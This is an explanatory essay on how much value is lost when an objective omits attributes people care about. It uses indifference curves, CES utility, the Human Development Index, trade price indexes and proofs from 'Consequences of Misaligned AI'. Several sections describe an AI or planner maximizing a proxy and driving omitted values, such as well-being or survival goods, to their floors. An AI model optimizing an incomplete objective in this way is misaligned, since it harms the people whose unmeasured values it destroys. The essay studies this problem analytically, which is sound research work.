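# How much is lost when an objective leaves out something people value: substitutes, complements and the shape of utility

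## Omitted values, substitutes and complements: the basic ideas

When people set a goal for a government, a company or a machine, they rarely include everything they care about. They choose a few things they can measure, such as income or test scores. Economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked how much is lost by leaving out the rest. Their answers range from a little to nearly everything, and much of the disagreement is over whether the things people value can substitute for one another.

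Suppose a town planner wants people to live well but counts only income and health, forgetting friendship. The planner has nothing against friendship, but people start working overtime on evenings they would have spent with friends, the hall where the choir met becomes a clinic, and the best-paid jobs are two hours away from anyone the applicants know. After some years, the townspeople are richer and healthier but have almost no friends. How bad is this outcome?

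How much the town loses depends on how well income and health can make up for a lack of friends. If enough of them can make up for it entirely, the town has lost nothing. If they can make up for it only in part, each further lost friend is harder to compensate for than the last. If they cannot make up for it at all, because money and long life are worth little without someone to share them, the planner has ruined the town.

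### The planner's town in numbers

An attribute is something that makes a state of the world better or worse for people, such as health, friendship or freedom. True utility is the function that measures how good a state is, counting all the attributes. The proxy is the objective that somebody actually maximizes. Here it leaves out at least one attribute, called the omitted attribute. The floor of an attribute is the lowest level it can fall to.

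This setup comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which models a person giving an incomplete goal to an AI system. Its opening example is King Midas, who wished for gold, left food out of the wish and starved. The model also applies when no machine is involved. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* applies it to a university department that maximizes its number of publications and stops caring whether the papers matter. To speak of true utility is to assume that there is some correct way to weigh attributes against each other, but not that anyone can write it down.

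If we combine income and health into one attribute, comfort, the town has two attributes, comfort and friendship. Suppose it has ten units of effort, each of which produces one unit of comfort or one of friendship, and people start with five of each. Friendship can't fall below one unit, because people go on liking their sisters and neighbors whatever the planner does. The planner moves effort into comfort until friendship reaches that floor, which leaves the town with nine units of comfort and one of friendship.

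The true utility of that result differs under three simple rules: adding the two attributes, multiplying them, or taking the smaller one.

| True utility | Start (5 comfort, 5 friendship) | Planner's result (9, 1) | Equally good: an even split of | Result if the floor were zero (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 10 units | 10 |
| Product | 25 | 9 | 6 units | 0 |
| Minimum | 5 | 1 | 2 units | 0 |

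The fourth column is the most useful. The scale of the scores is arbitrary, so the size of a drop means little by itself. Taking square roots turns a drop from 25 to 9 into a drop from 5 to 3, and a loss of about two thirds into a loss of 40%, without changing which states are better than which. A more meaningful measure is how small a town could be and still be just as good as the planner's, if it spent its effort well on everything. Under the product rule, three units of comfort and three of friendship would be enough. That takes six of the ten units, so the planner has in effect kept 60% of what the town had. This share, the kept fraction, is 100% under the sum and 20% under the minimum.

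The last column shows why the floor matters. If friendship falls to zero, the product rule and the minimum rule both give zero, however much comfort there is.

An objective can also go wrong by giving attributes the wrong weights, which is a separate problem from omitting them even when both lead to the same outcome. A planner who remembered friendship but gave it a tenth of the weight of comfort, and added the two up, would push the town to exactly the same outcome as one who forgot friendship. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) identifies conditions under which wrong trade-offs alone can lead to catastrophe even when the objective includes every attribute, although that result depends heavily on which states are feasible.

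### Straight, curved and L-shaped

Economists draw these differences as indifference curves. If friendship is on the horizontal axis and comfort is on the vertical axis, every point is a possible state of the town. An indifference curve joins all the points that people find equally good. Its slope at any point is the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one attribute just makes up for losing a small amount of the other.

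Under the sum rule, the curve is a straight line. One more unit of comfort makes up for one lost unit of friendship, even if it is the last unit of friendship. Attributes that can be exchanged at a constant rate like this are perfect substitutes. Oregon State University's open textbook chapter *Preference and Indifference Curves* gives the example of two brands of table salt. The rate need not be one for one. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Curvature of Indifference Curves* describes a shopper who always wants four small bags of tortilla chips in return for one large bag, however many of each they already have. The bags are still perfect substitutes because the rate never changes. So a person can value each unit of friendship as much as ten units of comfort, and friendship can be very important to them, yet they can still regard it as perfectly replaceable.

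Under the product rule, the curve bends. If people start with five units of friendship and five of comfort and lose friendship one unit at a time, it takes 1.25 extra units of comfort to make up for the first loss, about 2.1 for the second, about 4.2 for the third and 12.5 for the fourth. No amount of comfort can make up for the fifth, so the curve climbs ever more steeply and never touches the axis where friendship is zero. Someone who looked only at the first trade would underestimate how much comfort the later losses require.

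The minimum rule gives an L-shaped curve. In Macmillan's example, a third right shoe does nothing for a person with two left ones. Goods that people need in fixed proportion are perfect complements, and economists call the minimum rule Leontief utility. In the town, comfort beyond the level of friendship adds no utility.

Most pairs of goods fall somewhere between the salt and the shoes. Attributes are usually called substitutes when the curve is nearly straight and complements when it bends sharply. A single number, the elasticity of substitution, measures the bend, and a standard formula, CES utility, covers the whole range. Some bent curves, unlike the product's, reach the axis, which means that a large but finite amount of comfort would compensate for having no friends at all. Whether the curve for friendship reaches the axis matters more to the planner's town than its current slope.

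The shape of an indifference curve may also differ between poor and rich people. Macmillan's chapter describes a shopper choosing between bananas and strawberries. When she has barely enough to eat, she needs the calories and either fruit will do, so her curve is almost straight. Once she has plenty, she wants variety, and the curve bends. This is a classroom illustration, not a finding about friendship. But if values in general work this way, trade-offs observed in a poor town would be a bad guide to those in the rich town the planner is building.

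The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had to choose between these shapes for its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The index omits friendship, and UNDP acknowledges in *Human Development Index Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) that human development is much broader than any such index can capture. In 2010 UNDP stopped averaging the three scores and began taking the cube root of their product. Its stated reason is that a plain average lets high income substitute for longer life at a constant rate, whereas under a product the rate varies.

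Within the schooling score, however, UNDP still uses the plain average. *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) gives the example of Benin, where adults have had 3.2 years of school on average and a child starting now can expect 10.4. On a scale from 0 to 1, these figures become 0.213 and 0.578, which average 0.396. Multiplying them and taking the square root would give about 0.35. UNDP prefers the average because many developing countries have adults with little schooling and are eager to get every child into school, and it is willing to let children's progress make up for the adults' lack of schooling.

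The index also has floors, the levels at which a component scores zero. The floor for life expectancy is 20 years, because no country in the twentieth century fell below that. The floor for schooling is zero years, because societies can subsist without formal schooling. The index multiplies its component scores, so a country with a life expectancy of 20 would score zero overall, whatever its income. The floors are judgments about how low each component can go, and multiplication makes the index very sensitive to them.

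### Whether it falls, how far, and at what cost

Arguments about omission tend to run together three matters: whether the omitted attribute falls, how far it falls, and how much the fall costs.

The omitted value need not fall. If people with friends live longer, a planner who cares only about health has a reason to keep the choir. Another example is people's relationship with nature, which the Human Development Index leaves out. In December 2026 UNDP introduced a separate index for it, covering whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded. According to UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, countries at the bottom of the human development ranking average 0.62 on the new index and those at the top 0.61, with the lowest scores in the middle. People in poor countries live closer to nature and their economies do less damage to it. Rich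 countries emit more per person, but they protect habitats better and provide more open space in cities. No country single-mindedly maximizes the Human Development Index, though, so we can infer little from these figures about a planner who would.

Such a planner reduces friendship if it competes with comfort for the same time and money. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this kind of competition between all attributes. Under that assumption, as long as any effort goes into friendship, moving it to comfort raises the proxy, so a planner who keeps going until the proxy can rise no further leaves friendship at its lowest possible level.

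How far it falls therefore depends on where the floor is and on whether anyone stops the planner first. Neth points out that the result describes the long run and doesn't specify how fast the fall happens. A town that votes the planner out after two years may still have most of its choirs.

Even when the omitted good falls all the way to its floor, that alone does not determine how much is lost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the end state in their result may not even be suboptimal, and Neth gives an example in which it is the best state available. If one unit of comfort in the town is always worth two of friendship, and the two take the same effort to produce, the best policy is to produce no friendship beyond the floor. The planner who forgot about friendship then chooses the ideal policy by accident. With an L-shaped curve, however, a small fall causes a large loss. If friendship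 falls from five units to four while comfort rises to six, the town is only as well off as it would be with eight units of effort well spent. People have lost a fifth of what they had, even though every figure the planner tracks has improved.

From here on, the subject is how much is lost when an omitted value falls. An argument that a powerful maximizer will strip away whatever its objective leaves out can be correct without showing that the result is a disaster. Showing that also requires a premise about the shape of true utility.

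### Loss compared with what

Loss can be measured against either the best attainable state or the present state. Neth's "ideal proxy loss" is how much worse off people are than if the planner had maximized true utility, and "actual proxy loss" is how much worse off they are than if the planner had done nothing. Ideal loss is always at least as large as actual loss, because the best attainable state is at least as good as the present one.

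Maximizing a proxy can leave people better off than they were at the start but much worse off than they could have been. In Neth's example, people care about happiness and beauty, true utility is the sum of the two, and each further unit of either is harder to produce than the last. The world starts with two units of each, for a total of 4. Maximizing happiness alone brings happiness to about 4.25 and beauty to zero, a gain of 0.25 over the start. But the best attainable state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64, so the result is 2.4 units, or more than a third, below what was possible. If the world had started with three units of each, the same end state would have been worse than both the start and the best attainable state.

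Happiness and beauty are perfect substitutes in this example, yet optimizing the proxy still gives a result well short of the best possible. The loss depends on how goods are produced as well as on the shape of true utility. The planner's town lost nothing under the sum rule only because effort turned into comfort at a constant rate. When a good gets harder to produce the more of it there is, putting everything into that one good is wasteful, even if people would happily accept it in place of the others.

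Growth widens the gap between judging the outcome against the starting point and judging it against what was attainable. If a very capable planner increases the town's effort from ten units to forty while friendship sits at its floor of one, comfort is 39. Under the product rule, true utility is then 39, compared with 25 at the start, so people are better off than before. But an evenly balanced town could reach the same utility with about 12.5 units, so more than two thirds of the forty units are wasted. Under the minimum rule, true utility stays at the floor of one, so the growth does not benefit people at all. If the floor is zero, true utility is zero under the product rule too, however much the town grows.

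The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point about the whole future of humanity in *Better Futures* (2025), where he writes that a future could be truly wonderful compared with the present world and still fall radically short of what is possible. "Possible" has to be limited to what is feasible, or every state would look like a failure beside an imaginary one. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse take the best feasible future to be the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go.

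The right comparison depends on the decision. Townspeople deciding whether to let the planner start at all should compare the result with the present. If they are deciding whether to pay for a survey of friendship so that the planner can take it into account, they should compare the result with the best attainable state. Neth's rule is that the survey is worth doing as long as it costs no more than the ideal loss. A writer who calls an omission catastrophic may mean that people end up worse off than they are today, or only that they miss most of what they could have had, and the two claims need different evidence.

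Theorems, thought experiments and philosophical arguments about wholes and their parts show what would follow if human values had a particular shape. Evidence about their actual shape comes from what people pay, life-satisfaction surveys, people's judgments about losing a good completely, and the lives of those who have lost one.

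## How the shape of utility sets the size of the loss

The planner's town lost nothing when true utility was the sum of comfort and friendship, 40% when it was their product, and 80% when it was the smaller of the two. All three rules are special cases of one formula, which can be used to calculate how much a town loses when a planner forgets an attribute.

### One formula for the whole range

Economists call it the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces it to a 1961 paper on capital and labor by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. They were studying how firms substitute machines for workers, but the same formula can describe how people substitute one attribute for another:

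U = (a₁x₁^r + a₂x₂^r + … + aₙxₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Each x is the amount of an attribute and each a is a positive weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how fast the marginal rate of substitution changes as one attribute gets scarce. Suppose the town's ratio of comfort to friendship quadruples. If σ is 2, the amount of comfort needed to make up for a small loss of friendship doubles. If σ is 1, it quadruples, and if σ is 0.5, it increases sixteenfold.

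When σ is infinite, r equals 1 and the formula is a weighted sum, so the attributes are perfect substitutes. As σ approaches 0, the formula approaches the minimum rule, or Leontief utility. At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, because it contains 1/r and r is 0. But as σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas utility, a product in which each attribute is raised to a power equal to its weight and the weights add up to one. The town's product rule is the version with equal weights.

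The value σ = 1 is also a dividing line, because indifference curves reach the axes only when σ is above 1. In the town with σ = 2 and both weights equal to 1, utility is the square of √comfort + √friendship, which is 20 at the start, with five units of each. Twenty units of comfort and no friendship also give 20, so fifteen extra units of comfort would make up for losing all friendship, even though the comfort needed per unit of friendship lost grows without limit as friendship approaches zero. But the planner can provide only ten units of comfort, and with no friendship that gives a utility of 10, half the starting level.

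### What remains when one attribute goes

The same calculation works for any number of attributes. Suppose a unit of attribute i takes pᵢ units of resources to produce, however much of it there already is, and the town has R units of resources in all. For each attribute, define c = a^σ × p^(1 − σ), which is large if the attribute has a high weight and, when σ is above 1, if it is cheap. Maximizing true utility then gives two results:

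- The share of resources that goes to an attribute is its c divided by the sum of all the c's.
- The highest utility the town can reach is R × (sum of all the c's)^(1/(σ − 1)).

Now take away one attribute whose share of resources was s, and spend its resources on the others in the best way. If σ is above 1, an attribute at zero contributes nothing to the CES sum, so its c drops out. The sum of the c's falls to (1 − s) times its old size, and utility falls to

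(1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

times its old level. Because the highest attainable utility is proportional to R, a town with that fraction of the resources and nothing missing would be exactly as well off. So this is the kept fraction.

For σ below 1 the formula does not apply, because the exponent r is negative. As an attribute falls toward zero, its term in the CES sum then grows without limit instead of vanishing, which drives utility to zero. At σ = 1 utility is a product, so it is zero whenever one attribute is zero. In both cases the kept fraction is zero, however small the attribute's share.

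If the planner wastes the freed resources, for example by building clinics that nobody uses, the other attributes stay where they were. The kept fraction is then multiplied by a further (1 − s), which makes it (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1)). The table gives both cases for an attribute that took a tenth of the town's resources. Its last column shows the result if the attribute falls to 1% of its former level instead of to zero.

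| σ | Attribute gone, resources go to the rest | Attribute gone, its resources wasted | 1% of the attribute left, other resources go to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

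Most of the drop in the first column happens between σ = 2 and σ = 1. If we know only that σ is in that range, a complete loss could be equivalent to losing anywhere from 10% of the town's resources to nearly all of them. Between σ = 2 and infinity, the equivalent loss hardly changes.

The losses in the last column are much smaller. At σ = 1, losing the attribute completely eliminates all utility, but losing 99% of it reduces utility by only about 31%. Even if one millionth of the attribute survived, the town would keep 28% of its utility. Because utility approaches zero extremely slowly, a very low floor is enough to prevent a total loss. At σ = 0.5 the floor gives much less protection, since losing 99% of the attribute already eliminates 91% of utility. So "essential" in the mathematical sense, meaning that utility is zero without any of the attribute, covers both attributes that people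 could nearly do without and attributes whose shortage would ruin them.

The loss also depends on the share s. If the attribute took half of the town's resources, losing it would leave the equivalent of 84% of those resources at σ = 5 and about 0.1% at σ = 1.1. The formula also handles several omissions at once, with s as their combined share. A planner who left out nine tenths of what people would spend their resources on would still keep the equivalent of 56% of the town's resources at σ = 5, but only one part in ten billion at σ = 1.1.

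But a small share does not make an attribute unimportant when σ is 1 or less. An attribute can take only 1% of the resources because it is easy to provide, and people may still be unable to live without it.

### The same formula in trade statistics

Since the 1990s, economists have used this formula to account for new products when measuring the cost of living. Statisticians measure the cost of living by comparing prices in two periods, but a product that is new in the second period had no price in the first. The economist John Hicks suggested in 1940 that they use the price at which nobody would have bought it, known as the reservation price. With CES utility, people want at least a little of every product however expensive it gets, so the reservation price is infinite and Hicks's advice seems useless.

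Feenstra (1994) found a way around this in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*. His method computes an ordinary price index from the products on sale in both periods, then multiplies it by a correction that depends only on σ and on the share of spending that goes to those continuing products. If one new product appears and takes a share s of spending, the correction is (1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1)), which is the kept fraction again. A new product therefore lowers the cost of reaching a given level of well-being by the same factor as its disappearance would shrink the value of people's budgets.

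American imports seemed to rise too fast as Americans got richer, and Feenstra wanted to explain why. One suspected cause was that the price indexes ignored products from new supplying countries and so made imports look more expensive than they were. Correcting the indexes for six manufactured goods explained part of the puzzle. In *Bias in U.S. Import Prices and Demand*, Feenstra and Shiells (1996) extended the method to all U.S. imports and estimated that the official index overstated price growth by one to two percentage points a year. They also explain that no correction is necessary if new suppliers sell perfect substitutes for existing products, and that the correction for a given change in spending gets larger as σ approaches 1.

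*Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022) measures the loss by how much more a buyer would have to spend to be as well off without the product. For a product that makes up a tenth of spending, the buyer would have to spend 11.1% more at σ = 2 and 2.7% more at σ = 5. Dividing 1 by 1.111 and by 1.027 gives the 0.90 and 0.97 in the table. Diewert and Feenstra also explain how the loss can be finite when the reservation price is infinite. The benefit of a product is the area under its demand curve above the price people pay, and when σ is above 1 that area is finite even though the curve rises without limit.

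This literature has to assume that σ is above 1. Feenstra (2009) notes in *Measuring the Gains from Trade under Monopolistic Competition* that at σ of 1 or below, every good is essential and the gain from a new one is infinite. The assumption is safe for imported goods, because people lived tolerable lives before any particular foreign supplier entered the market. It does not carry over to friendship or freedom, because nobody has a similar record of a society from before they existed.

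Even for groceries, the CES formula may exaggerate the loss. Diewert and Feenstra used sales records for 19 varieties of frozen orange juice in one store near Chicago to compare CES utility with a quadratic function, under which buyers give up on a product once its price gets high enough. The estimated benefit from new varieties was about six times as large under CES. Part of the difference comes from the shape of the demand curve at high prices, where there are no data. But the estimates also differed at the prices buyers actually faced, where demand for the new varieties was about three times as sensitive to price under the quadratic function. CES describes substitution among all the juices with a single number, and it could not match the estimates from a more flexible function.

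Using that single number is a stronger assumption for human values than for juice. It would mean, for instance, that friends replace money exactly as easily as they replace family. A more realistic version puts attributes into groups. Suppose friends and family each take a tenth of the town's resources and replace each other easily, with σ = 5, while relationships as a group are hard to replace with anything else, with σ = 0.5. If the planner forgets friends, people turn to their families and the town keeps about 96%. If the planner forgets family as well, the town keeps nothing. Family takes the same share of resources as friends, but forgetting it too removes the last substitute. Whether people need an attribute therefore depends on how broadly one defines it and on what else is missing.

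The formula also assumes that each unit of an attribute is equally hard to produce, however much the town already has. If each further unit is harder to produce, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the kept fraction for perfect substitutes is lower than the 1.00 in the top row of the table.

### Additive utility can still punish a missing attribute

When true utility is a sum with a separate term for each attribute, the loss from leaving out one attribute depends on the shapes of the terms, which can differ greatly. Additive utility is therefore not necessarily safe for the planner, even when the objective leaves out only one term.

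The sum of logarithms, log(comfort) + log(friendship), is additive, but it goes to minus infinity as friendship falls to zero, so no amount of comfort makes up for having no friends. It ranks every state of the town as the product rule does, because the sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of the product. It therefore has the same indifference curves as Cobb-Douglas utility.

The sum of square roots is also additive, but it behaves like CES with σ = 2. If ten equally important attributes each get one unit of resources, the sum of their square roots is 10. If one attribute then gets nothing and the other nine share its unit equally, the sum falls to 9.49, a loss of about 5%.

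Every CES function with σ above zero has an additive version that ranks states the same way. Even at σ = 0.5, where omitting an attribute loses everything, one can write utility as −1/comfort − 1/friendship. Only the minimum rule has no additive version. Knowing whether true utility is additive therefore helps very little in predicting the loss from an omission. That loss depends on whether the omitted attribute's term has a finite value at the floor, and on how large that value is next to the other terms.

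This point is easy to miss when the formula does not match the goods described. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth under transformative AI, includes a case in which human consumption is the plain sum of two goods and the AI's objective counts only the first. The second good uses resources and adds nothing to the objective, so the AI cuts it to its minimum, typically zero, and humanity dies out. The paper's examples of the second good are fresh water, oxygen, nutrients and a survivable air temperature. The conclusion is right for oxygen, but it does not follow from the sum, because in a plain sum enough of the first good would make up for having no oxygen at all. It follows from a further assumption, stated in words, that people need the second good to survive.

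The blog post *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that people fear single-minded optimization partly because their utility is concave, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before. ("Goodharting" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.) In the post's example, a robot can earn rewards at either end of a row of squares but isn't sure which end its designers care about. If every turn at an end is worth the same as the last, the robot should go to the end that is more likely to matter and stay there forever. But if the rewards shrink even slightly with each visit, it should keep returning to both ends. The post concludes that a world with twice as much friendship but no fun worries us because our preferences are not linear.

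In the planner's town, where effort turns into each attribute at a constant rate, omitting an attribute causes a loss only if utility has some curvature or the omitted attribute gave more value per unit of effort than the others. But the size of the loss varies widely among concave functions. If each of the ten attributes contributes its amount raised to the power 0.9, which is only slightly concave and corresponds to σ = 10, omitting one is equivalent to losing about 1% of the resources. With square roots the loss is 10%, and with logarithms it is 100%.

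It also matters which quantity has diminishing returns. If utility is the logarithm of (comfort + friendship), it is concave in each attribute, but the two are still perfect substitutes, so a planner who forgets friendship does no harm. Returns diminish here only as the total of the two grows. *When Goodharting is optimal* acknowledges that "non-linear" is vague without specifying what utility is non-linear in.

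### Utility with a ceiling

People may also reach a point where more of an attribute barely helps. Economists and philosophers call utility bounded when no amount of resources can raise it above some ceiling. A ceiling may limit the damage from an omission, since a rich town is close to the ceiling on everything else, but this depends on where the ceiling applies.

Suppose x units of an attribute contribute x/(1 + x). One unit gives half of the maximum, ten units give 91% and a hundred give 99%. Suppose also that a town has ten such attributes and 1,000 units of resources, and that its objective leaves out one attribute. True utility might be the sum of the ten contributions or their product. The ceiling could also apply to the total, in which case the units of all ten attributes are added together before the formula is applied.

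| True utility | Utility lost | Kept fraction of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of ten terms, each with a ceiling | 10% | 8% |
| Product of ten terms, each with a ceiling | 100% | 0% |
| Total with a ceiling, resources go to the rest | 0% | 100% |
| Total with a ceiling, a tenth of resources wasted | 0.01% | 90% |

If utility is the sum of the ten terms, the town loses one of them, or 1/n of the total in general. Growth cannot make up for the loss, because the other nine terms are already close to their ceilings. If utility is the product of the terms, the town loses everything, as it would without any ceiling. When the ceiling applies to the total instead, the town loses almost nothing even if the planner wastes the missing attribute's resources, because 900 units of value are nearly as good as 1,000.

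*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, uses both the product and the ceiling to examine how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future. In its toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03. One low factor can make a future bad overall even if it does well on most of the others. The essay offers the model as one way to understand how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise good future. The fragility follows from the choice to multiply the factors, so the model is not evidence for it.

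The essay discusses ceilings on the value of good and bad things, not omitted attributes, but the same choice arises. Suppose the value of good things levels off once there are as many as one thriving star system could hold, and the harm from bad things levels off in the same way. In a civilization spread over 10²² stars, if one part in 10²² is bad, that amounts to a whole star system of bad things. If we apply the ceilings to good and bad separately and then add, the bad star system cancels more than half of the achievable value. If we first subtract the bad from the good and then apply a single ceiling, it makes almost no difference. Forethought finds the separate version more natural. Both versions have a ceiling, so having one doesn't determine whether this civilization is close to ideal or has lost most of what it could have had.

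### Five percent or ten percent

The first row of the table of ceilings gives two measures of the same loss. The town lost 10% of its utility, but it would be equally well off with nothing missing and only 8% of its resources, which is a loss of 92% measured in resources. With a million units of resources instead of 1,000, the utility loss would still be 10%, but the kept fraction of resources would fall to less than a hundredth of one percent. The rich town has so much of everything else that most of its resources add very little utility, so it could give up nearly all of them to get the tenth attribute back and be no worse off.

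A percentage of utility, like the scores in the planner's town, depends on an arbitrary scale. When people choose between outcomes that are sure to happen, their choices show only which outcomes they prefer. Economists call utility ordinal when only the order is meaningful, and cardinal when the sizes of the differences are meaningful too.

In the example with ten attributes and square roots, utility fell from 10 to 9.49, a loss of 5%. Squaring the whole sum leaves every preference unchanged, but utility then falls from 100 to 90, a loss of 10%. Raising the sum to the twentieth power makes the loss 65%. Even the minus infinity in the logarithmic version depends on the scale, because writing the same preferences as a product gives a state without friendship a utility of zero. The claim that nothing can compensate for the loss remains true under every such change, because it is about which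 states people prefer.

One way to fix the scale is to measure the loss in resources, as the kept fraction does. This measure is the same for every utility function that ranks states alike, and it shows in practical terms how much the town should be willing to give up to have the attribute back. In the square-root example, that is 10%, the figure in the table for σ = 2. The measure's weakness is that it also depends on the resources needed to produce each thing and, outside the CES family, on how rich the town is. A loss equivalent to 92% of a town's resources does not necessarily mean that its people are miserable.

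The other way is to use gambles. The worst relevant outcome gets a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. An outcome in between has a value of 0.9 if people find it just as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, this procedure gives a scale that is fixed once the two end points are chosen. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* takes this approach in its simplest model, which puts human and AI values on a common scale from the worst imaginable outcome to the best before comparing them.

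In the square-root example, let the town with all ten attributes have a utility of 1 and a town with nothing have a utility of 0. One resident might find the town with nine attributes as good as a 95% chance of the complete town and a 5% chance of nothing, so the missing attribute lowers that resident's utility by 5%. Another might find it only as good as a 90% chance of the complete town and a 10% chance of nothing, a loss of 10%. The two could agree about every choice between certain outcomes and differ only in how cautious they are. Their trades between comfort and friendship would not reveal this difference, because those trades involve no risk.

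Claiming that a loss is infinite also has strong implications for gambles. If a person judged gambles by the sum of logarithms, a life with no friendship would have a value of minus infinity, and the person would refuse any gamble with even a one-in-a-billion chance of that life, whatever the prize. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions exclude such preferences. One can still hold that no amount of comfort makes up for having no friends, but the friendless life then needs a finite value on a gamble scale.

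Forethought sets its scale with near-term extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. On this scale, a future has lost more than half of its possible value if an even gamble between extinction and the best feasible future would be better than having that future for certain. Someone who says that a rich, healthy and friendless world has lost most of its value, in this sense, should therefore prefer the gamble to that world. Forethought acknowledges in the essay that its conclusion looks less obvious in this light, since many futures that fall short by this test would still seem wonderful to the people in them.

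## What has been proved about maximizing an incomplete objective

The tables of kept fractions are based on the assumption that the planner drives friendship down to its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens under fairly weak assumptions. They also proved that the loss can then be arbitrarily large, but only under much stronger assumptions, which Neth has challenged.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

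In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute. True utility, U, is continuous and rises with every attribute. So does C, a function that measures the resources a state uses. A state is feasible only if C is zero or less, and each attribute has a minimum value. A person gives a robot a proxy that omits some attributes and rises with each one it includes. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, to move the proxy toward its highest feasible value.

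By Theorem 1, if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof is the same as the one given for the planner's town. As long as friendship is above its floor, moving some resources from friendship to comfort raises the proxy.

The proof doesn't use true utility, so Neth points out that the theorem also covers a proxy that people choose only because it usually correlates with what they want. If people care only about x and the proxy measures only y, maximizing y drives x to its minimum and the correlation disappears.

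Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. True utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute equals 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximizes only ad revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.07 each and reduces the others to zero, for a true utility of about 14.1.

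| Attributes in the proxy | True utility at the end | Utility lost | Kept fraction of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 17.3 | 13% | 75% |
| 2 | 14.1 | 29% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 25% |

These losses are serious but limited. True utility is a plain sum, but each attribute gets harder to raise the more of it there is. As a function of the resources spent on each attribute, utility is again the sum of square roots, with σ = 2, and the earlier formula gives the same 50% loss when half the attributes are omitted.

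### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 is about worlds with very low floors. Its condition concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have true utility of at least some level u, ignoring the floors. This set must be compact for every u, which means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must either make it infeasible or lower its true utility below u.

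The theorem is that this condition holds if and only if maximizing any incomplete proxy can lower true utility without limit, given low enough floors. More exactly, for any utility level u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, maximizing the proxy ends with true utility no higher than u if that attribute's floor is low enough.

The proof in one direction extends the swap from Theorem 1. Because the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, the proxy has a maximum on it. If the floor leaves room, lowering the omitted attribute at that maximum and using the freed resources to raise an included one gives a feasible state with a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy eventually passes that maximum, and utility is then below u. In the other direction, if the set isn't compact for some u, an attribute can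 increase without limit while utility stays at u or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this to construct a proxy and a path along which the proxy keeps rising but utility repeatedly returns to at least u.

Neth's example of happiness and beauty satisfies the condition. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. If the planner maximizes happiness, lowering the floor on beauty gives the following results.

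| Floor of beauty | Happiness at the end | True utility at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

In the last row, the planner gives up 100 units of beauty for about 0.07 units of happiness. The loss can grow without limit only if beauty can turn into ugliness and the ugliness can get worse forever.

In any one world, however, the floors are fixed, and utility can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its floor, so the loss is finite if the floors are. The theorem compares a series of worlds with ever lower floors. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper summed it up, roughly, as showing that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists.

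The recommender does not have such a region, although the paper presents it as a case of Theorem 2. Resource use depends on the square of each score, so a diversity score of −3 uses as many resources as a score of 3. Pushing diversity below zero would free no resources, and the final total is 14.1 even without floors.

### Unlimited loss with additive utility

Complementarity in the utility function is not necessary for unlimited loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this in their Proposition 1 using what they call the sensitivity of an attribute, which is the utility gained from a small increase divided by the resources it takes. The condition of Theorem 2 holds if:

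- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero;
- a further unit of any attribute always takes at least some fixed minimum of resources.

In the proof, no attribute can grow forever unless another one falls. Eventually, each unit of resources moved from the falling attributes to the growing ones lowers utility by at least a fixed amount. Without floors on the attributes, the robot can keep moving resources forever, so the total loss has no limit.

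For example, suppose a planner divides ten units of resources between comfort and friendship, and x units of either contribute 1 − e^(−x). Five units of each give a total of 1.99. A planner that values only comfort puts all ten units there, which gives 1.00, about half as much. But if friendship can fall to −5, comfort rises to 15 and the total is −146. Each term can contribute at most 1, so the loss would stay below 1 if neither quantity could be negative, but there is no limit to how far a term can fall once its quantity drops below zero.

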